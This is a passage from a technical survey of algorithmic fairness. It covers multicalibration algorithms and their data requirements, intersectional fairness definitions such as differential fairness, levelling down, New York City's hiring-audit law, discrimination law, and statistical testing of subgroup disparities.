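The algorithm starts from any set of scores, finds a subgroup whose scores don't match its observed rate, and moves them to that rate. Suppose 1,000 people all have a score of 0.3, and 300 of them have the outcome. The score is calibrated overall, but one subgroup of 200 people contains 100 of the 300, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.5. The remaining 800 people include the other 200 with the outcome, a rate of 25%, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.25.

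Each step reduces the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between score and outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), averaged over everyone:

| | Score of the 200 | Score of the other 800 | Mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.210 | |
| After the first correction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.202 | 0.008 |
| After the second correction | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.002 |

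Moving the score for a share s of the population by δ, to match the rate observed there, lowers the squared error by s × δ². Here the reductions are 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 and 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002.

The algorithm has to stop because each correction lowers the squared error, even though subgroups overlap and correcting one can make the scores for another less accurate. Suppose the algorithm acts only when the people concerned make up at least 5% of the population and their score is off by at least 0.1. Each correction then lowers the squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The error starts at 0.21 and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 420 corrections, however many subgroups the collection contains.

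Correcting one subgroup's scores sometimes exposes errors in others. In the earlier gerrymandered example, every score is 0.5, but the outcome occurs only for Black men and white women. If the collection contains Black women as well as the four marginal groups, the algorithm moves Black women's score to 0. The only women still scored 0.5 are then white, and all of them have the outcome, so the check on women fails and the algorithm moves white women's score to 1. The checks on Black people and white people then fail in the same way, and the algorithm moves Black men's score to 1 and white men's to 0, which corrects all four intersections even though the collection lists only one.

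The finished model is the original score followed by a list of corrections, such as "if this person is in the subgroup and the current score is 0.3, add 0.2". The list stays short because the number of corrections is limited. Scoring a new person requires every attribute the corrections use, including race or sex if those define the subgroups.

Finding the next subgroup to correct is a learning problem, like auditing for equal rates. The algorithm looks for a rule that predicts the remaining errors, which are the outcomes minus the scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated model is equivalent to weak agnostic learning up to polynomial factors, so the same worst-case hardness applies.

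The algorithm can also overfit, because each correction changes which people share a score and therefore what the algorithm checks next. Drawing a fresh sample every time would prevent this but waste data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use differential privacy, a set of techniques for answering questions about a dataset while revealing little about any single record. The algorithm submits its current average for a subgroup and receives only the reply "close enough" unless the average is clearly wrong, in which case it receives a slightly noisy answer. Because these answers depend so little on any single record, they cannot closely reflect chance patterns in the sample.

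They also proved that multicalibration need not make a model much worse. For any existing model, there is a multicalibrated one whose squared error is higher by less than 6α. This bound is informative only when α is small. At α = 0.05 it allows an increase of 0.3, but even scoring everyone 0.5 gives a squared error at most 0.25 higher than using the true probabilities. The arithmetic above is a better reason for optimism, since a correction based on exact averages always reduces the error. Real corrections use estimates, and whether they help deployed models is an empirical question.

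### One score for many decisions

Researchers have since proved that multicalibrated scores are useful for more than fairness. Most models are trained to minimise one loss function, a formula for how bad each kind of mistake is, but the people who use them often need to weigh mistakes differently. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that estimates whether someone has an infectious disease. Letting that person go for a walk carries a different risk from letting them work in a nursing home. A model trained for one of these decisions may be poor for the other, and recalibrating its scores will not always fix it, because the best way to combine the inputs can change with the loss function.

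An omnipredictor is a single score that serves all of these decisions. Each user applies a fixed formula for their own costs, without further data or training, and does almost as well as the best rule for those costs in a chosen class. In the example above, suppose the outcome is a disease, a missed case costs 3 and a needless treatment costs 2. The formula is then to treat anyone whose score exceeds 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. With the original scores, nobody is treated, and the 300 missed cases cost 900. With the corrected scores, the subgroup of 200 is treated, and the 100 needless treatments and 200 missed cases cost 800. A clinic with different costs would apply a different cutoff to the same scores.

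Gopalan and colleagues proved that a model multicalibrated over a class of rules is an omnipredictor relative to that class, for all convex loss functions that meet a mild smoothness condition. A richer version of multicalibration extends the guarantee to each subgroup separately, so that good decisions for the majority cannot hide bad ones for a minority. The guarantee only compares the model's decisions with those of rules in the chosen class, so it is weak if all of those rules are poor. The theorem also fails for some non-convex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a stronger theorem that covers those losses too and requires only multiaccuracy and overall calibration, provided that the multiaccuracy tests suit the losses.

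### Scores that survive a comparison with reality

A model's score for one patient can't be checked against a measured probability, because the patient either survives five years or does not, and nobody can repeat the five years. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines good scores without assuming that anyone can observe such probabilities. For example, a medical board might receive patient files with five-year outcomes that are either real or simulated using the model's score as the probability of survival. The model satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no test in a given class can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones by more than a small margin.

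The uncorrected scores of 0.3 would fail, because simulation would produce about 60 positive outcomes in the subgroup of 200 when there are really 100, and a board that counted the outcomes would notice. After the correction, simulation produces about 100.

Dwork and colleagues showed that passing the board's tests is equivalent to multiaccuracy if the board sees only files and outcomes, and to multicalibration if it also sees each patient's score. Tests are more demanding if the board can also query the model about invented patients or read its code. Under plausible assumptions about computation, a model that passes these tests must sometimes be far more complex than the tests, whereas a fairly simple model can pass when the board sees only past scores. So a model can satisfy every efficient test of its historical predictions and still fail a test that uses queries. Dwork and colleagues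 conclude that if courts use risk scores, auditors should be able to query the model.

Scores can pass without being true individual probabilities. If half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible test can tell which are which, a score of 0.5 for everyone passes. A board with better data or more computing power might reject those scores.

### How much data multicalibration needs

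Recent work uses a slightly different measure of multicalibration error. It multiplies each subgroup's average gap between the scores and the outcome rates at those scores by the subgroup's share of the population, and the error ε is the largest of these products. The subgroup of 200 above had a share of 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, so the error was 0.04. Because the gap is again weighted by subgroup size, with ε = 0.01 the scores for a subgroup with 2% of the population may be off by 0.5 on average. The 2017 definition limits the gap itself, but only for subgroups above the minimum size γ, and it needs more data as γ shrinks.

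Collina and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* that about 1/ε³ records are enough to achieve multicalibration error ε on a finite collection whose size is at most polynomial in 1/ε, and that in the worst case no method can succeed with substantially fewer. For calibration on the whole population alone, 1/ε² records are enough, because a model can give everyone the same estimated average. Halving the error therefore takes eight times the data for multicalibration, compared with four times for whole-population calibration. The guarantee for the original correction algorithm required about 1/ε⁷ records, so halving the error took 128 times the data.

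The worst case behind this result is a population with roughly 1/ε types of people. The subgroups overlap so that a model can be multicalibrated only if its scores are close to the true rate for nearly every type. Estimating one rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² records, so estimating 1/ε rates takes about 1/ε³ records.

A short, fixed list of subgroups requires far fewer records. Three overlapping subgroups divide the population into at most eight cells, and a model can use the average outcome in each cell, which takes about 8/ε² records. The higher rate therefore does not apply to an auditor who cares only about a few named groups.

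The algorithms that first achieved 1/ε³ produced randomized scores, so two identical people could receive different scores by chance. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show why drawing each score once and keeping it does not always work. Suppose half the population never has the outcome and half always does. A model gives people of the first type a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 2/3 otherwise. It gives people of the second type a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 1/3 otherwise. A third of the people scored 1/3 have the outcome, as do two thirds of those scored 2/3, so the randomized model is perfectly calibrated. But if everyone of the same type must get the same one of these two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

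The problem arises when many people share the same recorded profile. If no profile were common, the random draws would average out. Noarov and Roth therefore estimate a range for the outcome rate of each profile in the data, which is narrow for common profiles and wide for rare ones. They train a randomized model whose scores must stay near these ranges, then fix its random choices. The resulting model gives people with the same profile the same score and still needs only about 1/ε³ records, compared with about 1/ε⁶ for the best earlier guarantee for deterministic scores.

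Asking only for multiaccuracy and overall calibration, which can miss the errors by sex in the table of women and men above, takes less data. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, found the rates for this too. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and assuming a moderate number of subgroups, the rates compare as follows:

| Requirement | Records needed | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
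| Calibration on the whole population | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, randomized scores | 1/ε^(5/2) | 1,800 | 100,000 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, deterministic scores | 1/ε^(8/3) | 2,900 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, either kind of score | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |

The weaker requirement often suffices for making good decisions under many loss functions, so the saving is more useful for that purpose than for ensuring that a score means the same thing for everyone.

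Predicting more than an average takes more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that jointly predicting the mean, variance and skewness of an outcome, such as the length of a hospital stay, takes about 1/ε⁵ records.

### Learning without listing the subgroups

The methods that need about 1/ε³ records process each subgroup in the collection, or each member of a finite set that stands in for it. That is impossible for most of the rich collections that motivated multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs only a learning oracle. It uses about d/ε³ records, where d is the VC dimension of the class, and a polynomial number of oracle calls. The best earlier methods of this kind needed about 1/ε⁷ records.

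Avoiding the list requires more records. With unlimited computation, 1/ε³ + d/ε² records are enough. For linear threshold rules over 18 attributes, d is 19, so at ε = 0.05 the formulas give about 150,000 records for a learner restricted to the oracle and 16,000 for one with unlimited computation. Okoroafor proved that the extra data are unavoidable once d reaches roughly 1/ε, for any learner that has access to the class only through a polynomial number of oracle calls. The proof uses a class in which a few revealing subgroups are hidden among a huge number of random ones. The oracle can almost always answer a query with a random subgroup that fits at least as well, so the learner has to infer the pattern from the records. A learner with access to a description of the class would not face this obstacle.

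### Why measuring someone else's model can be harder than training one

A regulator usually receives a finished model and wants to know its multicalibration error. Okoroafor proved that estimating this error can be NP-hard, even for classes of rules where the best-fitting rule can be found quickly. By contrast, anyone who can learn a class of rules can also audit for equal rates over that class.

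The difficulty comes from adding up gaps across scores. A subgroup's scores may be too high at 0.2 and too low at 0.7, and both errors add to the total. The oracle can find the worst subgroup only after the auditor has specified which direction of error to look for at each score. A model with ten distinct scores has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of directions, which an auditor could try one by one. With 20 scores there are about a million, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Grouping 100 scores into ten bands makes the search feasible, but opposite errors within a band can cancel and go undetected.

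To show that no shortcut exists in general, Okoroafor turned a known hard problem, MAX-CUT, into an audit. The task in MAX-CUT is to divide the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible cross between them. Each point becomes a score, and its side becomes the direction of error at that score. An efficient auditor who could always estimate the error to within a small percentage could therefore approximate MAX-CUT more closely than computer scientists believe any efficient algorithm can.

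This is a worst-case result, and many real models may be easier to check. As with equal rates, a regulator can confirm a violation just by counting, but here ruling out a serious one can be hard even with a perfect learning oracle. A developer who used Okoroafor's algorithm would have a guarantee from the training method that a regulator might be unable to confirm by measuring the finished model. Regulators may therefore have reason to ask for evidence about training as well as access to the model.

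An auditor can still estimate the error to within a factor of √m, apart from sampling error, using fewer than 4m oracle calls for a model with m scores. With 100 scores, the factor is 10, so an estimate of 0.02 means the true error is between about 0.02 and 0.2.

The alternative is to measure swap multicalibration error, which allows a different subgroup at each score. At every score, the auditor finds the worst overestimate and the worst underestimate and keeps the larger of the two, then adds these up across scores. This takes only 2m oracle calls for a model with m scores, or 200 for a model with 100. In effect, the audit also covers subgroups that combine different groups at different scores, such as women scored 0.2 together with pensioners scored 0.7.

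The two errors can differ a lot. In an example adapted from Okoroafor, a model has ten equally common scores. Each score covers two equally common profiles, one with a true rate 25 percentage points above the score and one with a true rate 25 points below it. The collection has ten subgroups, each made up of the higher-risk profile at one score and containing 5% of the population. The ordinary error considers one subgroup at a time, so it is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The swap error combines all ten, so it is 10 × 0.0125 = 0.125.

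A low swap error is enough to pass a model, since the swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error. A high swap error does not show whether any single subgroup in the collection fares badly, because the ordinary error may be up to m times smaller. Developers can prepare for this kind of audit by using the original correction algorithm, which looks for errors one score at a time and also keeps the swap error low.

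The swap audit needs about md/ε² records, compared with (m + d)/ε² for the ordinary error. For 20 scores, d = 19 and ε = 0.05, that is about 150,000 records instead of 16,000. With too few records, either estimate tends to be too high, because chance gaps in both directions count as errors and the audit then picks out the largest. If ten people each have a true probability of 0.5, the share of them with the outcome will differ from 0.5 by about 12 percentage points on average. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) measured this effect in simulated peer review and credit data, where the true probabilities are known. Those probabilities have zero multicalibration error, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size tested. An auditor therefore needs to know how much error would appear by chance alone before treating a positive estimate as a fault in the model.

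## Protecting only the intersections of recognised attributes

Much of this difficulty comes from the size of the subgroup collection. Some researchers want a far smaller collection, containing only intersections of attributes with legal or historical significance, such as race, sex and disability. Every intersection on the list would then get the same protection, however few people it contains. Their reasons are moral as well as practical, since employers have discriminated against Black women as Black women, whereas people grouped by a weighted sum of 18 attributes usually have no shared history. Critics reply that any list of attributes is arbitrary too.

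Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, developed this view into a mathematical definition. They wanted it to protect groups defined by any one attribute or any intersection of several, including small minorities, and to correct systematic differences between groups. They argue that gaps in measured merit or risk often reflect poverty, racism and other unfair conditions, so a model that accurately predicts students' grades will reproduce the effects of those conditions. They therefore require similar outcomes across groups. They consider multicalibration weaker from a civil rights perspective because it requires only accurate scores. They also reject size weighting because it relaxes the requirement for the small minorities they want to protect.

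### A limit on the ratio between any two intersections

Differential fairness, the definition that Foulds and colleagues propose, leaves size out. A model is ε-differentially fair if, for every possible decision y and every pair of intersectional subgroups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(decision y in subgroup i) / P(decision y in subgroup j) ≤ e^ε.

If ε is zero, every subgroup has the same rates. Larger values allow larger ratios. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in four subgroups and accepts these shares of them:

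| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Black | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Both races | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |

The largest ratio between two intersections is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so ε = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. For race alone or sex alone, the ratio is 0.45/0.3 = 1.5, so ε = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. An auditor who checked each attribute separately would notice a problem but greatly underestimate it.

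The inspiration was the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It treats a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's. The 80% threshold corresponds to ε = ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, and the lender fails the rule even on single attributes.

However, meeting the four-fifths rule does not guarantee an ε of 0.22, because differential fairness also limits the ratio between refusal rates. If a bank accepts 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is about 0.95, so the bank passes the four-fifths rule. But it refuses 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, so ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Which ratio matters more depends on the decision. When nearly everyone gets a loan, being twice as likely to be refused seems a serious disadvantage, but a rule that compares only acceptance rates will not detect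 it.

### Why coarser groups need no separate check

If a model is ε-differentially fair on the finest intersections, it is also ε-differentially fair on every coarser group. For example, the acceptance rate for all women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, weighted by their numbers, so it must lie between those two rates. The ratio between the acceptance rates of any two coarser groups is therefore at most the ratio between the highest and lowest rates among the intersections, which is at most e^ε. The same argument applies to refusal rates.

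It also works for any union of intersections, such as Black men and white women together. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor who checks the 1,024 intersections that specify all ten attributes has covered all 59,049 conjunctions. Size-weighted parity lacks this property. In the gerrymandered example, joining Black men and white women doubled the weighted disparity.

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the property with an invented university whose admission rates they adapted from data on kidney stone treatments. Applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate than those of gender B within each of two races, but at a lower rate overall, because most gender A applicants belong to the race with the lower admission rate. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Refusal rates across the four intersections range from 6.9% to 31.3%, so ε is 1.51. It is 0.23 for gender alone and 0.87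 for race alone, so the guarantee holds despite the reversal.

A small ε on each attribute separately does not guarantee a small ε at their intersections. The gerrymandered classifier has an ε of zero on race and on sex, but an infinite ε at the intersections because it never accepts a Black woman.

If women mostly apply to departments that reject most applicants, a university may admit women at a lower rate than men without treating them worse. Foulds and colleagues therefore offer a version of their definition that compares subgroups only within each department. They also state a theorem that fairness within every department implies fairness overall, but this can't be true in general. Suppose one department admits 80% of every subgroup and another admits 10%. Each has an ε of zero, but if most men apply to the first and most women to the second, the overall rates will be far apart. The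 two comparisons can disagree, so a university has to choose whether to compare subgroups within departments or overall.

In their experiments, the accuracy lost by lowering ε varied a lot. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by defendants, an ordinary classifier was 70.0% accurate, and its largest ratio between intersections was about 2.5. Training for differential fairness cut the ratio to about 1.2 and accuracy to 68.6%. Training for size-weighted parity gave an accuracy of 69.0% but left the ratio at about 2.3. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict high income, even training with a target ε of zero reduced the ratio only from about 8.3 to 5.0, while accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%.

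### Worst-case ratios and what they leave out

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes a simpler measure of the same kind. The auditor picks any metric, computes it for every intersection, and divides the smallest value by the largest. A result of 1 means equality. For acceptance rates, requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 extends the four-fifths rule to intersections. The lender in the table fails this test, with a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

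They applied it to a model that predicts which law students will pass the bar exam. Among students who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.24% of Asian women and 6.5% of Black men, the lowest and highest rates among eight subgroups. The ratio of these rates is about 0.04. The model correctly predicted success for the other 99.8% of Asian women and 93.5% of Black men, and the ratio of those rates is 0.94. Ratios between small error rates can be extreme even when the absolute gap is moderate, so an auditor should report the rates as well.

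A more serious problem is that a developer can improve a ratio by making the best-off group worse off. The lender above could reach an ε of zero by accepting 20% of every subgroup, which would not help Black women. Philosophers call this levelling down. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two models by the share of deserving people they accept. The first accepts 50% in the worst-off group and 60% in the best-off. The second accepts 65% and 95%. Every group does better under the second model, yet the first counts as fairer under differential fairness applied to these rates, because 0.60/0.50 is less than 0.95/0.65.

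Maheshwari and colleagues found that training methods meant to promote fairness often level down. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they trained models to recognise smiling and compared 16 intersections of four attributes. Without any fairness method, the false positive rate was 8% in the best-off subgroup and 36% in the worst-off. A method called FairGrad raised these rates to 14% and 39%, yet its differential fairness score was slightly better. Adversarial training, in which a second model tries to guess the protected attributes, gave lower rates than using no fairness method, at 7% and 32%. Some differences between methods are small enough to be noise, and the researchers count a method as levelling down if it harms either the best-off or the worst-off subgroup, even if it helps the other. Their results suggest that the benefits of fairness methods shrink as attributes are added.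 The best method lowered the worst-off group's false positive rate by 26 percentage points with one attribute and by 3 points with four.

Levelling down can go unnoticed because the best-off and worst-off subgroups usually contain few people, so overall accuracy hardly changes. To expose it, Maheshwari and colleagues propose α-intersectional fairness, which scores a model as

α × (error rate of the worst-off group) + (1 − α) × (a measure of the gap).

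Lower scores are meant to indicate fairer models, and α sets how much weight the worst-off group's own treatment gets. However, their formula for the gap is wrong. It divides the best-off group's error rate by the worst-off group's, which gives 1 when the groups do equally well and falls as their error rates diverge. Subtracting that ratio from 1 fixes the formula. With this correction, the first of the two models above is fairer when α is below about 0.81 and the second is fairer when α is higher, which matches the switching point they report. Their published scores seem to use the uncorrected formula, so the error rates are better evidence than the scores.

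*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that developers level down out of mathematical convenience, and that neither equality law nor ethics gives them a reason to. This is convincing for accuracy, since nobody benefits when a model makes more mistakes about white men, but less so for jobs or university places. If an employer has 100 vacancies, hiring more Black women means hiring fewer people from other groups, which is redistribution rather than levelling down. A sensible requirement would therefore limit the ratio and set a minimum level for the worst-off group, at least where one group can gain without another losing.

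### Counting how many people face a large disparity

Bounding the ratio for every intersection requires a decent estimate of every rate, and with ten or more attributes some intersections will have no members in the data. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, relax the requirement. Their definition takes two people drawn at random from those who received the same decision and compares how common that decision is in their two subgroups. A model is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if the ratio of these two rates exceeds e^ε for at most a share δ of such pairs.

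For the lender in the table, one pair in six has a ratio above 1.5, so the model is probably fair with ε = ln 1.5 and δ = 0.17. Now suppose Black women are only 1% of applicants and the other three subgroups are 33% each. With the same acceptance rates, fewer than one pair in a hundred has a ratio above 1.5, so the model would pass with δ = 0.01. The relaxation therefore protects small subgroups less than large ones. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge this and suggest that a model which discriminates against one person in a thousand may be fair "to an extent". As δ shrinks to zero, the definition becomes differential fairness again.

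They also prove that an auditor can infer intersectional fairness from single attributes, which are much easier to measure, if the protected attributes are independent of each other both in the whole population and among people who received the same decision. The intersectional ε is then at most the sum of the ε values for the separate attributes. This bound can fail without the second condition. In the gerrymandered example, race and sex are independent among all 400 people, but everyone accepted is either a Black man or a white woman, so knowing an accepted person's race reveals their sex. The separate ε values add up to zero, but the intersectional ε is infinite.

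With two yes-or-no attributes and yes-or-no decisions, algebra shows that these two conditions can both hold exactly only if at least one attribute makes no difference to the decisions. The lender in the table comes fairly close but does not meet both, since 0.41 + 0.41 = 0.81 after rounding and the true value is 0.92.

For the general case, Molina and Loiseau proved that a model is probably fair with

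ε = (sum for the separate attributes) + 2√2 × s/√δ,

where s measures how far the attributes are from satisfying the two conditions. An auditor can estimate every quantity here from the full sample, without needing enough people in each intersection. But the extra term grows quickly. With δ = 0.1, an s of only 0.1 adds 0.89 to ε, which multiplies the allowed ratio by about 2.4.

They tested this on 1990 US census data, with about 2.5 million records and eight protected attributes at a time. The sum for the separate attributes was reasonably close to the true intersectional value on average, but the guaranteed bound was far above it. They describe their bounds as "not very effective". Estimates improved when they merged attributes into pairs or larger groups wherever there were enough data. Single-attribute figures can therefore give a rough idea of intersectional unfairness, but they are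 of little use to an auditor who needs a guarantee.

### Keeping the subgroups that are large enough to measure

Another response to scarce data is to drop the smallest intersections from the collection. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* that this can remove nearly all of them. The Communities and Crime data, with 18 protected attributes converted to yes-or-no form, allow 262,144 full intersections. Only 1,180 of these have any members, and dropping those with at most 1% of the records removes 1,175 and leaves five.

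Dropping small intersections also breaks the guarantee for coarser groups. The rate for all women, for example, depends partly on the women in the dropped intersections. Kim and colleagues therefore add the marginal groups back. Their definition, subgroup-subset fairness, takes any chosen list of sets, each a union of intersections, and requires the model's scores to have a similar distribution inside and outside each set. This is stricter than requiring equal acceptance rates. They recommend including all marginal groups, all combinations of two attributes, and any full intersection above a minimum size.

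The estimation error depends mainly on the number of people in the smallest set or its complement, and grows only slowly with the length of the list. To train a model, they use a single adversary that searches over weighted combinations of the sets, rather than one for each set. On three datasets with few tiny subgroups, their method did about as well as the best older methods. On Communities and Crime, it balanced accuracy and single-attribute fairness better than the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues. But their main subgroup measure was weighted by size, so these results show little about small intersections, and they accept that they cannot guarantee fairness for those. A Black woman with a rare combination of other attributes is protected as a woman, as a Black person and as a Black woman, but not for the full combination.

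Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is the largest gap that the exact search for conjunctions finds between a subgroup's share of accepted people and its share of rejected people. It covers every conjunction of recognised attributes but gives less weight to small ones. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* also proposes using it to compare training data with a census, to find people the training data underrepresents.

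Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is a compromise between two standard distances. The first is the largest gap in any one of the finest intersections, so it can miss many small gaps that add up across a broader group, such as all women. The second, total variation, adds up the gaps across all the finest intersections, but in the worst case the data needed to estimate it grow exponentially with the number of attributes. For Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, they grow only linearly. By the paper's formula, an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 78,000 records in each dataset for 10 yes-or-no attributes and about 142,000 for 20, even though 20 attributes produce over a million finest intersections.

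As with weighted disparity, the trade-off is weaker protection for small subgroups. If Black women are 1% of applicants and a model accepts half of all applicants but no Black women, the discrepancy for Black women is only 0.02, while the differential fairness ε is infinite.

In their 2026 method for training models under these measures, Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions to linear threshold rules for two reasons. A conjunction describes one recognisable set of people, for whom somebody could design a remedy, while a linear rule may join parts of several sets. Requiring fairness only on conjunctions is also less restrictive, so it reduces accuracy less.

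### New York City's hiring audits

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires intersectional measurement. It prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law has been in use since 2023, and the city's detailed rules took effect on 5 July of that year.

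The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations. The ratio is the category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The rule goes further than the federal guideline behind the four-fifths rule, since official guidance from 1979 said that employers did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. But the city sets no minimum ratio. Employers must publish the results, and a low ratio does not by itself make a tool illegal.

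In a worked example from the rules, a tool passes the four-fifths rule for sex and for race and ethnicity separately but fails it at an intersection. Among the 2,571 applicants, the impact ratio is 0.98 for women and at least 0.84 for every racial and ethnic category. The lowest ratio at an intersection is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, just below the 0.8 threshold.

That figure comes from 7 selections out of 17 applicants, and with one more selection it would be 0.90. The rules allow auditors to leave a category out of the ratio calculation if it contains less than 2% of the data. These women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could exclude the only category that falls below 0.8. Native American men and women together are 1.6% of the applicants, so an auditor could also leave them out of the comparison by race. The employer must still publish the excluded category's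 number of applicants and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason for the exclusion, so readers can work out the ratio.

The 2% threshold is a poor test of whether a category has enough data. A second example in the rules has only 168 applicants, so a category of four people makes up 2.4% of the total and cannot be excluded. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for every other category would have been a quarter lower. A minimum number of people, or an error margin for each ratio, would make more sense.

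Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole or most heavily weighted factor in a decision, or overrules other factors, including human judgment. Employers largely decide whether their own tools meet this test, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit among them.

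Enforcement has also been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. So far, the law has shown that intersectional ratios are easy to calculate once an employer has the data, but it has provided little evidence on whether publishing them changes hiring.

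### How the law treats combined discrimination

American courts have become more receptive to combined claims since the General Motors case. In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), a federal appeals court ruled that the university's fair treatment of Asian men and white women would not defeat an Asian woman's claim. In 2024, California added protection for combinations of characteristics to its civil rights laws. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, which covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. That leaves such cases mostly to private plaintiffs and the states.

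Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 addresses combined discrimination, but successive governments did not bring it into force. In 2025 the Labour government was still collecting evidence on how to strengthen protection. The section covers combinations of only two characteristics, and only direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of those characteristics. Even if it were in force, a Black woman could not use it to challenge a neutral scoring rule merely because the rule had worse results for Black women.

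In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a combination of sexual orientation and age could not support a discrimination claim if neither ground supported one separately. Under that reasoning, an employer could escape liability for a gerrymandered outcome. On pay, however, the EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026, expressly recognises discrimination based on sex combined with other protected grounds. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but as Němeček and colleagues point out, it does not specify how to measure it, so developers can still choose a measure that checks each attribute separately.

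## Letting statistical tests decide which subgroups to report

In New York's worked example, a single selection decided whether a category fell below the four-fifths threshold, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. Some statisticians want auditors to search well beyond a fixed list of attributes but report only disparities that are unlikely to be due to chance. But a wide search produces many false findings, and guarding against them makes real disparities in small subgroups harder to detect.

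### False findings in a wide search

If a model treats a subgroup fairly, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of reporting a disparity. An auditor who runs 100 independent tests on a perfectly fair model will therefore flag five subgroups on average. The chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

This chance of making at least one false finding is the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For the 2,592 intersections in the European example, each test would need a significance level of 0.05/2,592, or about 0.00002. Himmelreich and colleagues describe this correction for separate groups but do not settle how to handle overlapping ones. The guarantee still holds when subgroups overlap, but the correction is then stricter than necessary. Women and Black women share members, so tests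 on the two groups tend to produce false findings together, which the correction does not take into account.

### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity that exists. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing that it is only 80% accurate on some subgroup. For a one-sided test against the known overall rate, the subgroup needs about

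n = ( (z₁ × √(0.85 × 0.15) + z₂ × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.85 − 0.80) )²

members. Here z₁ is the number of standard errors by which the measured accuracy must fall short of 85% before the test reports a disparity, and z₂ is the extra margin that makes this happen 80% of the time. For a single test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842, so

n = ( (1.645 × 0.357 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.05 )² ≈ 340.

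After a Bonferroni correction for 2,592 subgroups, z₁ rises to 4.12 and n to about 1,300.

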